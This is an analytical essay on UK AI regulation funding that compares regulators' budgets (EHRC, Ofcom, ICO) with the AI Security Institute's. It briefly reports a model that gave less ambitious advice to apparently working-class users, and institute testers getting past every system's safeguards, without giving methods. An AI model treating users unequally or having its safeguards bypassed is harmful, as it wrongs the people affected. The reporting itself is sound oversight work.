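A parliamentary question in June 2023 asked how much of each regulator's budget went on AI, and how many staff worked on it wholly or partly. Maria Caulfield, then an equalities minister, replied for the Equality and Human Rights Commission that 20 to 25 people spent part of their time considering how AI affected their area of work. She gave no number for staff who worked only on AI. The commission had also spent about £160,000 directly on AI in 2022/23, excluding staff costs. Her reply is republished in Parallel Parliament's *Government Equalities Office* (2023).

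That £160,000 was about 0.9% of the EHRC's spending that year, but it excludes salaries, the commission's main cost. If, for example, the 20 to 25 people each spent one day a week on AI, their time would equal four or five full-time posts. At roughly £70,000 a post, about the commission's recent average, salaries would bring the total to around half a million pounds, or a little under 3% of its spending. The true figure could be half or double that, because Caulfield did not say how much time each person spent on AI.

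She also said the EHRC would have limited flexibility to put more resources into AI in 2023/24, because its budget would stay the same in cash terms. Ministers expected regulators to start applying the white paper's five principles that year.

### The EHRC's frozen budget

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who now chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the regulator's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012. She said that when this amount was set, it was the minimum the EHRC needed to perform its legal functions. She called the unchanged budget "a 35% cut over the last 10 years".

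She was broadly right about the freeze. In its *Annual report and accounts 2024–2025* (2025), the commission traces the £17.1 million to a 2012 financial review and describes its budget since then as "largely static" in cash terms. But 2012 was about 14 years before the hearing, not ten. The £17.1 million was also the amount the review concluded the commission needed, so the commission may not have received exactly that sum every year afterwards.

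The commission's budget was £17.10 million for 2023/24 and £17.50 million for 2024/25, which the government raised to £17.85 million in October 2024 to help with staff costs. The budget then fell to £17.157 million for 2025/26, less than the commission had spent the year before, even though employers' National Insurance and pay were both rising. Stephenson expected a small cost-of-living increase for 2026/27.

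The 35% figure is too high by the commission's own calculation. The commission used the Bank of England's inflation calculator, which is based on consumer prices, to work out that £17.1 million in 2012 was equivalent to £24.2 million by the time of the 2024/25 accounts. Its original 2024/25 budget of £17.5 million was £6.7 million less than that, a real-terms cut of about 28%. The lower budget for 2025/26 makes the cut about 29% against the same £24.2 million. If prices had risen another 4% by the time Stephenson spoke, the cut would have been about 32%. A 35% cut would require prices to have risen 54% since 2012, but the commission's calculation implies a rise of about 42%.

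A cut of about 30% is still severe for an organisation that spends most of its money on people. The gap between £24.2 million and the 2025/26 budget is about £7 million, enough to pay for roughly 100 more staff at the commission's average cost per employee. In March 2025 the commission employed the equivalent of 189 full-time staff, 14.5 fewer than a year earlier. Starting from 2012 also leaves out earlier cuts, and the commission's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* measures the fall in its budget from 2010.

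The commission's duties grew in the meantime. Stephenson mentioned gender pay gap reporting, under which the commission has to pursue employers that miss the deadline. Since October 2024 it has also enforced a new duty on employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment. The commission therefore has to divide its staff between AI, the newer duties Parliament has added, and its older work on disability, race and other grounds of discrimination.

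According to its accounts, the commission spent £17.27 million in 2024/25, about £580,000 less than its revised budget. The underspend was more than three times what it had spent directly on AI in 2022/23, so a sceptic of its case could ask why it did not use the money for AI.

The commission underspent partly because it had expected its staff costs to exceed its budget by £1 million and left posts empty to save money. Its new London office was also cheaper than expected, and the 2024 election delayed some projects until the following year. The commission could not have relied on these savings, which arose during the year, to pay for permanent AI staff. But the underspend shows that its budget was not the only limit on its work that year.

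### What the money buys, and what it leaves out

In 2024/25, 79% of the EHRC's spending went on staff, 17% on offices, IT and other corporate costs, and about 1% on payments to commissioners and committee members. That left £534,000 for outside help, including barristers, translators and website improvements. A single long court case about an AI system could use a large part of that.

The commission has nevertheless backed at least one such case, that of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's help.

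Much of its other AI work is advice, which costs less than litigation. It studied how local authorities consider equality when they buy and use AI, and ran a webinar on this for more than 60 people. It also joined discussions about police use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In November 2024 it recommended that the police inspectorate urgently examine the technology. The inspectorate's programme, published in March 2025, included an inspection of science and technology that covered facial recognition. This suggests that a small regulator can sometimes get a larger body to do work that the regulator could not afford, although the commission cannot make the police follow the inspectors' advice.

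Stephenson said the regulator could do more with more money in areas including AI in social security and criminal justice. She cited the tax authority's attempt to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, she said, they had not left permanently. Some had come home by a route the travel data did not record, such as the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. She also cited a Home Office study of the facial recognition algorithm used on the police national database, in which false matches reached 9.9% for black women.

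She thought the commission had strong enough powers under the Equality Act to investigate problems like these. It can demand the data behind a system if it suspects discrimination. But she said it lacked the capacity to do so more often.

Stephenson made a good case that the commission is short of money, but she did not show how much more it needs for AI. At the hearing she gave no price for a social security investigation or a team of AI specialists. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, asked her to write with details of what else the commission could do and what it would cost, and she agreed.

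### Ofcom and the ICO gave different answers

At the same hearing, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether regulators needed more money, technical expertise or legal powers. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said the biggest challenge was how fast AI products change, but that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it. He said Ofcom had hired around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, but did not say whether the 60 were among the 100.

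At an assumed cost of £100,000 each, Ofcom's 60 AI experts would cost £6 million a year, about a third of the EHRC's budget. Breeze said Ofcom regulates around 150,000 services under the Online Safety Act, many of them small and some based abroad. Some of the experts may work on broadcasting or telecoms, so well under 60 could be available to examine a chatbot or an image generator.

Breeze's answer concerned Ofcom's existing duties, so it need not contradict what Ofcom's chief executive told MPs two years earlier, before the 2024 election. She said the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget cap flat for years and warned that new duties would need new money. AI work outside Ofcom's existing duties could still require more staff, and Breeze noted that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within online safety law.

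William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, took a position between the other two. "We can always use more to do more," he said, "but we work within the envelope we have." He thought the ICO should concentrate on the areas where it could have the most effect. Since its remit covers personal data in every industry, this means not pursuing some possible investigations. Malcolm gave no figures for AI staff or spending, so it is unclear from his answer how tight the budget is.

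The ICO may be able to pass some of its costs on to the companies it examines. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is giving it the power to require a technical report on an AI system from an outside expert, at the company's expense. This could allow a regulator with few machine-learning specialists to have a complicated model tested. It would still need staff who can choose which companies to examine, write the instructions and judge the expert's work.

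All three witnesses had reasons to present their organisations as they did. The EHRC wants a larger grant from ministers, and Ofcom has reason to reassure MPs that it can use the new powers and duties Parliament has given it. But Ofcom's claim is consistent with the number of specialists it has hired, and the EHRC's accounts support most of Stephenson's claim. The shortage is probably much worse at some regulators than at others.

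The headline of Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) presents Stephenson's main complaint as a finding about AI regulation in general, although Breeze had said that the pace of change was Ofcom's biggest problem. Three regulators gave evidence that day, but the article counts at least 13 British regulators with a role in AI.

In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government said it would discuss future capacity with regulators before the spending review, which gave the institute its £240 million in June 2025. Stephenson told the committee that the government had not had this discussion with the EHRC. Breeze and Malcolm did not say whether it had consulted their organisations.

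The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its findings on 14 September 2026 and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Ministers had two months to reply. On 1 December, more than two weeks after the deadline, they had still not responded, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which campaigners and researchers sent to the prime minister.

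### What happened to the £10 million

In February 2024, ministers promised £10 million for regulators' AI skills and practical tools. Later that year, they were asked in a parliamentary question how much of it they had allocated. The department's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, gave no amount. The department said it was still designing the funding mechanism, expected to launch the fund that summer and would allocate the money over the 2024/25 and 2025/26 financial years. Split evenly, that would have been £5 million a year for all the regulators together.

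Labour won the general election in July 2024 and in October set up the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit in the science department whose job was to stop regulation from holding back new technology. By autumn 2025 the office was running an AI Capability Fund for regulators. It described the fund as new and put that year's awards at £3.6 million (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025).

It is unclear whether the £3.6 million came out of the £10 million. Both were meant to improve regulators' AI skills, and the awards came in the second of the two years over which ministers had planned to spend the £10 million. If the £3.6 million was part of that money, it made up a little over a third of it, but if it was separate, it isn't evidence of how much of the earlier promise ministers kept. It is also unclear which regulators received money from the £10 million in 2024/25, and whether the government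 renewed it after March 2026.

This uncertainty affects any comparison that uses the £10 million, because regulators could have received much less than that headline figure. Critics who divided it by 14 or 90 regulators in 2024 were dividing the amount promised, since there was no figure for actual spending at the time.

### Grants for using AI and for regulating it

In September 2025 the government promised £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability. At about the same time it gave £800,000 from the AI Capability Fund to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the FCA work together. These sums total £3.5 million, close to the £3.6 million that the Regulatory Innovation Office reported that year as the fund's total. The two sums probably make up most of the fund, so adding all three figures would count much of the money twice.

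A regulator can spend an AI grant on learning to supervise companies that use AI, or on using AI to do its own work faster. A grant to the MHRA, for example, might pay for experts who check whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for all patients, or for software that helps staff process applications. Both uses might be worthwhile, but only the first directly increases a regulator's ability to deal with harm caused by AI.

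The 2025 money supported both kinds of work, with more of the named projects on the side of using AI.

| Recipient | What the money was for | Regulating AI or using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | A tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure | Using it |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Analysing air accident reports with AI and speeding up the adoption of drones | Mainly using it |
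| MHRA | Tools to help its experts make faster decisions | Using it |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Exploring how to regulate AI in nuclear installations | Regulating it |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | An online library of digital rules for businesses | Neither directly |
| ICO | Studying whether companies could test products more freely under supervision | Partly regulating it |

*Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the UK government announcement that covers the £2.7 million, describes the Ofgem and aviation projects, among others. In it, ministers hoped that better AI skills would let regulators "streamline the regulatory environment" and bring new technologies to market sooner. The Regulatory Innovation Office similarly said the fund helps regulators adopt tools such as AI to speed up approvals and reduce the burden on business. The Office also funded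 the MHRA's tools and the ICO's study, though possibly from another of its budgets.

The clearest example of money for regulating AI is the £261,028 awarded to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the nuclear industry's safety regulator, for a project running from September 2025 to March 2026 (*ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability*, 2025). The regulator planned to use a regulatory sandbox to explore AI systems that interpret images and sort data in nuclear installations.

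Safety was only part of the purpose of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). The regulator wanted to support economic growth through faster and more predictable decisions, and to reduce hazards at old nuclear sites more quickly. These aims can fit together, since a robot that inspects a contaminated building might speed up the work and spare a person the radiation. But the main aim was to help the industry adopt AI safely, rather than to find and stop harmful uses of it.

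The £800,000 library is harder to classify. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2025) described it as a single place where innovators could find the rules that apply to their digital products. It could prevent harm if it helped more companies understand and follow the law, but it would not fund investigations of those that did not.

The fund's design also favoured some regulators over others. The fund awarded money through a competition, and many of the projects were about approving products or infrastructure faster. Ofgem and the MHRA have many approvals to speed up. The EHRC has no power to approve or refuse AI products in advance, so it had less to offer such a fund, even though its chair was publicly complaining that it was short of money for AI work.

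Short grants are also a poor way to pay for enforcement. An investigation can easily last longer than the seven months the nuclear regulator had for its project, and a machine-learning specialist with other job offers may not accept a post that ends in March. A regulator could use such a grant to build software or train existing staff, who would keep the skills after the money ran out. It would need a larger annual budget to employ more investigators permanently.

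At a hearing three weeks after the regulators gave evidence, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, nevertheless cited the fund when peers asked about enforcement (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked whether the ways of getting redress could handle AI harms on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that people causing harm would automate faster than those defending against it. He said the fund was intended to help regulators keep up, and that Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers.

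Ofcom's hiring is good evidence of greater capacity at one regulator, but the companies Ofcom regulates mainly pay for it. The fund is weaker evidence because so many of its projects were designed to speed up approvals. Faster software could free some staff for investigations if managers reassigned them, but Narayan gave no figures for this.

In 2024, ministers asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI. They later asked 19 for plans and yearly progress reports, in a letter the UK government published as *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*. The letter went to the ICO, the CMA, the FCA and the MHRA, among others, but not to Ofcom or the EHRC.

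## Is the comparison fair?

Ministers initially announced £100 million of public money for the institute and £10 million for regulators' AI work. People who quote these figures together usually want to know about something other than the announcements, such as whether regulators can cope with AI. Other sums suit those questions better, and some give very different ratios.

### How the ratio changes with the sums compared

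Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years, 2023/24 and 2024/25 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). That averages £50 million a year. Ministers planned to hand out the regulators' £10 million over 2024/25 and 2025/26, or £5 million a year, according to the answer republished by Parallel Parliament. The yearly ratio is still 10 to 1, although the two periods overlap in only one year.

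The institute's allocation for 2025/26 was £66 million, but it is unclear how much the regulators received. If they received only the £3.6 million AI Capability Fund, the ratio was about 18 to 1. If they also received £5 million from the earlier promise, their total was £8.6 million and the ratio was a little under 8 to 1.

Comparing the institute with a single regulator gives a smaller gap. The institute's £60 million for 2026/27 is about 3.5 times the EHRC's £17.1 million. If the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 raises the institute's budget to £100 million a year, it will be nearly 6 times the EHRC's. But the EHRC is by far the smallest of the six regulators in the previous section, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI.

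Adding up all six regulators' budgets reverses the result. Together they have more than £1 billion a year, at least 17 times the institute's £60 million. That total still leaves out most regulatory bodies, since the UK government's *Action Plan regulators and regulation support growth* counts over 100 bodies involved in regulation.

A fairer comparison would count only what the regulators spend on AI, which requires some guesswork. The EHRC probably spent a little under 3% of its budget on AI in 2022/23. Ofcom's 60 AI experts might cost £6 million a year, which would be 3% of a £200 million budget. If the six regulators together spent 3% of their combined £1 billion on AI, the total would be £30 million, half the institute's allocation. The EHRC estimate could be out by a factor of two in either direction, which would put the total between £15 million and £60 million. The FCA accounts for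 a large part of the £1 billion, and the share it spends on AI could be quite different.

| Comparison | Institute to regulators | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | £100m to £10m, or 10 to 1 | What ministers first announced for each | Timing, and the regulators' existing money |
| Yearly average | £50m to £5m, or 10 to 1 | How quickly the new money was due | The periods mostly differ |
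| 2025/26 only | £66m to between £3.6m and £8.6m, or 18 to 1 down to 8 to 1 | New money in the same year | AI work paid for from ordinary budgets |
| The EHRC alone | £60m to £17.1m, or 3.5 to 1 | The institute's size beside a small regulator | The bigger regulators |
| Six regulators' whole budgets | £60m to over £1bn, or 1 to at least 17 | Which side has more money overall | Most of the £1bn is not for AI |
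| AI work at the six | £60m to perhaps £15m–£60m, or 4 to 1 down to 1 to 1 | Roughly what each side spends on AI | Rests on estimates for two regulators |

The institute probably spends more on AI than these six regulators combined, but the ratio is likely closer to 2 to 1 than 10 to 1.

### Why 10 to 1 can mislead

The £100 million had to pay for a new taskforce, which started without researchers, testing software or agreements with AI companies. The £10 million was extra money for regulators that already had offices, lawyers, investigators and legal powers. The 10 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't show whether the regulators had enough money overall.

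The costs of research and enforcement also depend on different things. When the institute finds a weakness in a model, the finding applies wherever people use that model, so its costs depend mainly on how many models it tests and how hard each is to test. A regulator's costs depend more on how many organisations use AI. An audit of one recruitment company does not show whether the next one discriminates, although published guidance and the threat of a fine may influence both. These differences do not establish how large either budget should be relative to the other.

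Officials gave specific reasons for paying for research. Mian said that companies should not be left to check their own work, and that evaluation was a young science in which the case for public funding was "extremely high". Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the Bletchley Park summit, told the same hearing that private companies didn't know enough about extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. These are good reasons to have an institute, but they don't imply that enforcement needs little money.

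The £10 million was for research and practical tools. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI project funding for raft of UK regulators aims to lower hurdles* that the £2.7 million of September 2025 was largely for speeding up regulators' own processes. Very little of the new money was clearly for investigating companies, so the usual reading, that ministers valued research ten times as much as enforcement, also misdescribes the £10 million. A comparison limited to enforcement might look worse for ministers than 10 to 1.

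### What the ratio still shows

The regulators' combined budgets are large, but they are mostly committed to existing duties. The FCA has to supervise banks and insurers whether or not they use AI, and the EHRC has to enforce the duty to prevent sexual harassment. A regulator whose budget stays the same can take on AI work only by doing less of something else or by becoming more efficient. Ministers had more choice over new money, so the way they divided it is reasonable evidence of their priorities.

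The commitments also differed in length. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Mian said ministers wanted to create certainty. The regulators' fund, announced three months later, was to last two years. The institute could therefore offer a specialist a career, which a regulator relying on the fund could not.

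Ministers also seem to have had growth in mind when they decided which regulators to press for AI plans. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle described the 19 regulators they wrote to as covering the industries that could gain most from AI, including finance, law and the life sciences. These are not necessarily the industries where AI does the most harm.

The 10 to 1 figure covers only the tax money that ministers announced, and some regulators can add AI staff without it. The companies that Ofcom regulates pay for most of its AI experts, who probably cost more in a year than the £5 million that ministers planned for all regulators. The EHRC has no such income, so the ratio describes its position better than Ofcom's.

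### Do they do separate jobs?

Critics and ministers often treat the institute as responsible for future dangers and regulators as responsible for present harms. In February 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told peers and MPs that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" with a deeper understanding of models before companies release them (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said regulators mostly check compliance after release.

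Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked him which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it. The main example he could think of was the legal conditions on automated decisions about people. She observed that Britain had no prior approval regime for AI like the one for medicines. The institute does not fill that gap, because it cannot stop a release.

The boundary between future and present harms is much less clear. In 2023 the institute planned to study privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, all of which concern existing regulators. It did some of this work early. Clifford described a demonstration, shown at the Bletchley summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested they were working class. He considered unacceptable bias a safety risk, and Mian thought the divide between present-day and existential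 risks had been "massively oversold".

The government dropped bias as a focus of the institute in 2025, but kept other present harms in its remit and added more. Kyle listed fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse among the crimes the institute would study. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* describes a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, that would look for ways to prevent abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Ofcom also deals with such images online, and the FCA with some kinds of fraud.

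The AI Security Institute has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Its cyber testing covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Regulators can use this gap to roughly estimate how soon criminals could have a capability that only a company's safeguards now keep from them.

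The institute and regulators work on some of the same harms at different stages. The institute might discover that a model produces abuse images when a user rewords the request, and the developer might fix the model for all its users. If the developer refuses, or a website uses a different model, someone with legal powers has to act. The overlap on discrimination has mostly gone, so the institute's budget does little for the EHRC's work.

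### How the institute helps regulators

The 2023 plan said the institute would share its findings with regulators where appropriate. The institute might also give parts of government the technical support they needed to understand AI systems, and it might develop methods for checking whether a system complied with British rules. A regulator with no machine-learning staff could benefit considerably from this help without any increase in its own budget.

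Narayan gave Ofcom as an example of this. He said the institute coordinated with the regulator and often spoke to its representatives, partly so that Ofcom could use its powers earlier in an AI system's development. He also said the institute helped build understanding across government of the risks to children. In those answers he described contact and advice, but no tests for an Ofcom investigation or courses for its staff, so his evidence does not show how much work the institute saves Ofcom. Ofcom also has its own AI experts, so it is one of the regulators that need the help least.

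The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could help more regulators. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other countries' safety institutes and some independent evaluators already use it. Regulators would not have to pay for a licence, but they would need staff who can design tests and interpret the results. Inspect would do little for a regulator that has no such specialists and cannot hire them.

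### What the next million pounds would buy

A better test than whether the budgets are equal is what an extra million pounds a year would achieve at the institute and at the regulators. Ministers could make the budgets equal by cutting the institute's £100 million to £10 million, but that would not enable any regulator to open another investigation. They could also do it by giving regulators another £90 million for faster approvals, which might do nothing for people harmed by AI.

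| Recipient | Share of its yearly budget | What £1 million a year could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| EHRC | About 6% | About 14 staff at £70,000 each |
| AI Security Institute | Under 2% | Six or seven technical experts at £150,000 each, or five research grants of £200,000 |
| Ofcom | Under 1% | Ten AI experts at £100,000 each |

The £150,000 and £100,000 are the assumed costs used earlier, and the £70,000 is roughly the commission's average. The £1 million would increase the commission's size the most, but it might do more good elsewhere. Fourteen caseworkers might win redress for people whom a faulty system wrongly refused benefits. Six researchers might find a flaw that would have helped someone make a weapon, or they might find nothing the developer had missed.

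Evidence on the institute's results is encouraging but incomplete. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" and, citing the science department's annual report, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. A minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were, whether the companies would have found them anyway, or how many more the institute would find with a larger budget.

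More money may also not be what the institute lacks most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. Extra testers would have had none of those models to test during that time. Testing also achieves less once a flaw is known. At the February hearing Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, pointed out that in the institute's December 2025 report its testers had got past the safeguards of every system. If so, stronger safeguards, or a power to require them, would add more than another team confirming that safeguards can be broken.

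DSIT estimates that each pound of public research and development money generates £8 of net benefits in the long run. This is an average across all public research, from medicine to space, so it can't establish the value of the institute's spending. Applying it to the institute's £60 million would give £480 million of net benefits for each year's spending, but the institute's main benefit may be preventing rare disasters, and an extra pound can generate much more or less than the average one.

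The ICO's audit of recruitment tools is the best evidence that regulators' work gets results, since the companies accepted its recommendations at least in part. To use it in this comparison, one would need to know what the audit cost and how many applicants were treated more fairly afterwards.

Even excellent results from small schemes for regulators would be little evidence of the value of another investigator, because the schemes have different aims. In a year-long pilot, four regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, jointly gave free advice to businesses with AI or digital products. Whittaker, in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, reports that they received 30 applications, answered nine in full and helped with 11 in part. That output is modest, and it reflects help for businesses seeking advice, not for people harmed by AI. DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation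 report* (2026) covers grants intended to remove barriers to innovation and help companies bring products to market faster.

Regulators can be limited by their legal powers as well as by money. Some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act in early 2026, and Narayan was asking Parliament for powers to bring them in. Until the law changed, Ofcom could not have enforced the Act against those chatbots, even with more staff. The EHRC, by contrast, lacks capacity rather than powers, according to its chair. The costed list of extra work she agreed to send the human rights committee would be a useful test of that claim.

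An extra million spent on discrimination by AI would probably achieve more at the EHRC than at the institute, which has moved away from the subject. For cyberattacks and weapons, the institute is the better choice because the EHRC has no role there. Choosing between these uses requires weighing frequent harms to identifiable people against less likely harms to a great many people, which can't be done with a budget ratio.

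## Was the UK institute's money new, or taken from other work?

Most of the institute's money came from the government's research budget, which does not normally pay for regulators' casework, so ministers are unlikely to have taken it directly from regulators. The institute could still have left regulators worse off if ministers would otherwise have given them more money, or if it hired specialists they needed. Three questions help distinguish these possibilities: which budget supplied the money, whether regulators' funding fell after April 2023, and whether staff or duties moved to the institute from other bodies.

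### Which budget supplied the money

Ministers announced the first £100 million on 24 April 2023, about six weeks after that year's Budget and partway through a three-year spending period. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* called it "initial start-up funding", on top of about £900 million for computing. Two weeks later, in a reply republished by Parallel Parliament, Paul Scully, then a technology minister, listed it separately from the computing money, £117 million for doctoral training in AI and £100 million for BridgeAI, a programme to spread AI in industries such as construction. Ministers had therefore not simply relabelled money from one of those programmes.

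That November, the science department said the institute's money would come from the research and development budget. It did not say how it had made room for the institute in that budget. It may have used money the Treasury had already given it. In that case, the £100 million was new to the taskforce but not to the government, and some other research got less money or started later. Or the Treasury may have added money from the reserve it keeps for unplanned spending.

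The department may not have had to cut anything to fund the institute. Its capital budget, which covers most research, was £13.8 billion for 2024/25, according to DSIT's budget request to Parliament. This was about £765 million more than the original budget for the year before. The increase could have paid for the institute's £100 million more than seven times over, though the department could also have spent it on something else.

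DSIT (2025) described the institute's £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30 as money to continue its existing work, and included it in a £58.5 billion research budget for the same four years. The £240 million was therefore mostly a renewal. It also honoured the previous government's 2023 promise to fund the institute for the rest of the decade.

Other programmes in the plan did not visibly lose money to the institute. Between 2025/26 and 2026/27, the institute's allocation falls, while seven of the other eight lines rise. The eighth, Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, drops by £615 million. DSIT attributed this to the winding down of a scheme that had guaranteed British researchers' EU grants, and to an automatic correction in what Britain pays. None of the nine lines is for a regulator. The largest is for UK Research and Innovation, which will spend the equivalent of the institute's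 £60 million annual allocation in about two and a half days.

These are plans, and the department said it might move money between programmes. For example, if a space project underspent and the department gave the institute £5 million of the savings, the money would be new to the institute but total research spending would not change.

The £120 million announced in October 2026 is the most likely to be new money. HM Treasury called it "additional" and announced it as part of a Budget, when the government can raise total spending. *Budget 2026* states that all the policy in the Budget is "fully funded over the forecast", but this claim covers the whole package and does not link the institute's money to a particular tax or saving. The Cabinet Office, which now runs the institute, may still have to find some of the money from its existing budget.

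| Money | Source | Official description | New to the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million (2023) | Research budget, but it is unclear how the department made room | "Initial start-up funding" | Uncertain |
| £240 million (2025) | Science department's research budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Funding to "maintain current operations" | Mostly a renewal |
| £120 million (2026) | October 2026 Budget | "Additional" | Probably |

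Accounting rules also make it harder to transfer the institute's money to regulators, which mostly need day-to-day funding rather than capital. For 2026/27, DSIT asked Parliament for £15.2 billion of capital but only £918 million for day-to-day spending. The institute's £60 million is about 0.4% of the capital request and 6.5% of the day-to-day request, so converting it from capital to day-to-day money would have been a large change for the department. The Treasury could still have permitted it.

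### Did regulators' funding fall after April 2023?

If the institute had taken money from regulators, their funding should have fallen, or grown more slowly, after the taskforce was announced. The EHRC has the strongest complaint of any regulator about its budget, but its freeze began in 2012, before the taskforce existed, and its budget stayed roughly flat for two years after the taskforce was set up.

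The EHRC's money also came through a different department from the taskforce's. The taskforce belonged to the science department, while the EHRC's sponsor in June 2023 was the Equality Hub, a unit in the Cabinet Office, according to the reply republished by Parallel Parliament. Ministers had set both departments' budgets up to March 2025 in a spending review in October 2021, 18 months before they announced the taskforce's £100 million. The institute moved into the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but the same reorganisation moved the EHRC's sponsor out, so the two bodies have not shared one department's budget.

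The EHRC's budget fell by about £700,000 in 2025/26 from the previous year's revised figure. The institute's allocation that year was £66 million, so about 1% of it would have covered the cut. A critic could reasonably call this a poor choice of priorities, but it isn't evidence that the institute caused the cut, because the EHRC's budget had been under pressure for more than a decade and many other programmes were competing for the same money.

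The claim that the institute's money was taken from other work is even weaker for regulators funded by levies. Ministers raised the data protection fee, the ICO's main source of income, by about 30% in February 2025, so the ICO's income was due to rise while the institute was growing.

Ofcom is a partial exception, because the Treasury caps its budget. The cap mainly limits how much Ofcom may collect from companies, so the Treasury could have raised the cap without cutting the institute's budget. But Ofcom also keeps part of the income from radio spectrum licences, which would otherwise go to the Treasury.

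### How regulators could still have lost out

Spending on AI could have prevented an increase in a regulator's budget. The EHRC asked ministers for extra funding for AI in June 2023, and its budget stayed flat. If officials had been preparing to offer it £2 million a year, and the Treasury had refused because the government had just spent £100 million on AI, the loss would not appear in any published account.

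This could happen even though the two bodies had different sponsors. Every department asks the same Treasury for money, and a chancellor deciding how much to spend on AI may well think about the total. Civil servants also have to choose which requests to press, and a new institute with the prime minister's support would have been easier to argue for than a larger grant for an existing regulator.

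If regulators lost money to the institute, it most likely happened in the June 2025 spending review. According to the EHRC's chair, the government had promised regulators a discussion about AI capacity before the review but never held it. The institute's £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion that Civil Service World reported for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Any money regulators lost to AI spending probably went more to computing and support for British AI companies than to the institute.

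The institute may also have helped regulators get money. Ministers offered them the £10 million in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit had made AI safety a political priority. Without the taskforce and the summit, regulators might have waited longer or received less. This is about as well supported as the idea that regulators would have received a larger grant without the institute, since both depend on what ministers would otherwise have done.

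### What happened to the older AI bodies

Britain had three other government AI bodies when ministers announced the taskforce, and all of them closed or changed their names within a year.

| Body | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Helping government and companies use data and AI responsibly | Its advisory board ended in September 2023, and it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 |
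| AI Council | Independent experts advising ministers on AI, including skills and business use | Closed in 2023 |
| Office for AI | Civil servants who developed the government's AI policy | Became part of the science department's AI policy directorate |

The timing looks suspicious because the ethics centre lost its board in September 2023, just as the taskforce was publicising its own advisory board, with members from AI research and national security. Ministers were clearly changing the people they consulted, and outside experts on data ethics lost a formal role.

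But the closures displaced less than they might seem to. The AI Council was a group of part-time advisers, so closing it would have saved very little money. It had also spent much of its time on skills and the wider use of AI, so it was not mainly an ethics body. The Office for AI's civil servants kept making policy under another name. Matt Clifford was already praising the "AI policy directorate" in his evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023.

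The ethics centre's staff also kept working after their board had gone. One of their projects was a standard for public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use, for example to help decide who receives a service. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, complained that public bodies had published only six records in more than a year, and that the white paper did not mention the standard. Emran Mian, the senior official at the hearing, accepted that there was more to do. But publication was voluntary and had already been slow before the taskforce existed. In February 2024 ministers made the standard compulsory for central government departments, which later published dozens more records.

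The government also funded research on the ethics of AI while it built the institute. In June 2023 UK Research and Innovation announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a network of universities studying how to develop and use AI responsibly. That money, like the taskforce's, came from public research funding.

### Where the institute found its staff

The institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), its former department's annual report. If many of them had come from regulators, the institute would have weakened those regulators even without any cut to their budgets. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the taskforce was hiring from universities and industry, and did not mention hiring from regulators.

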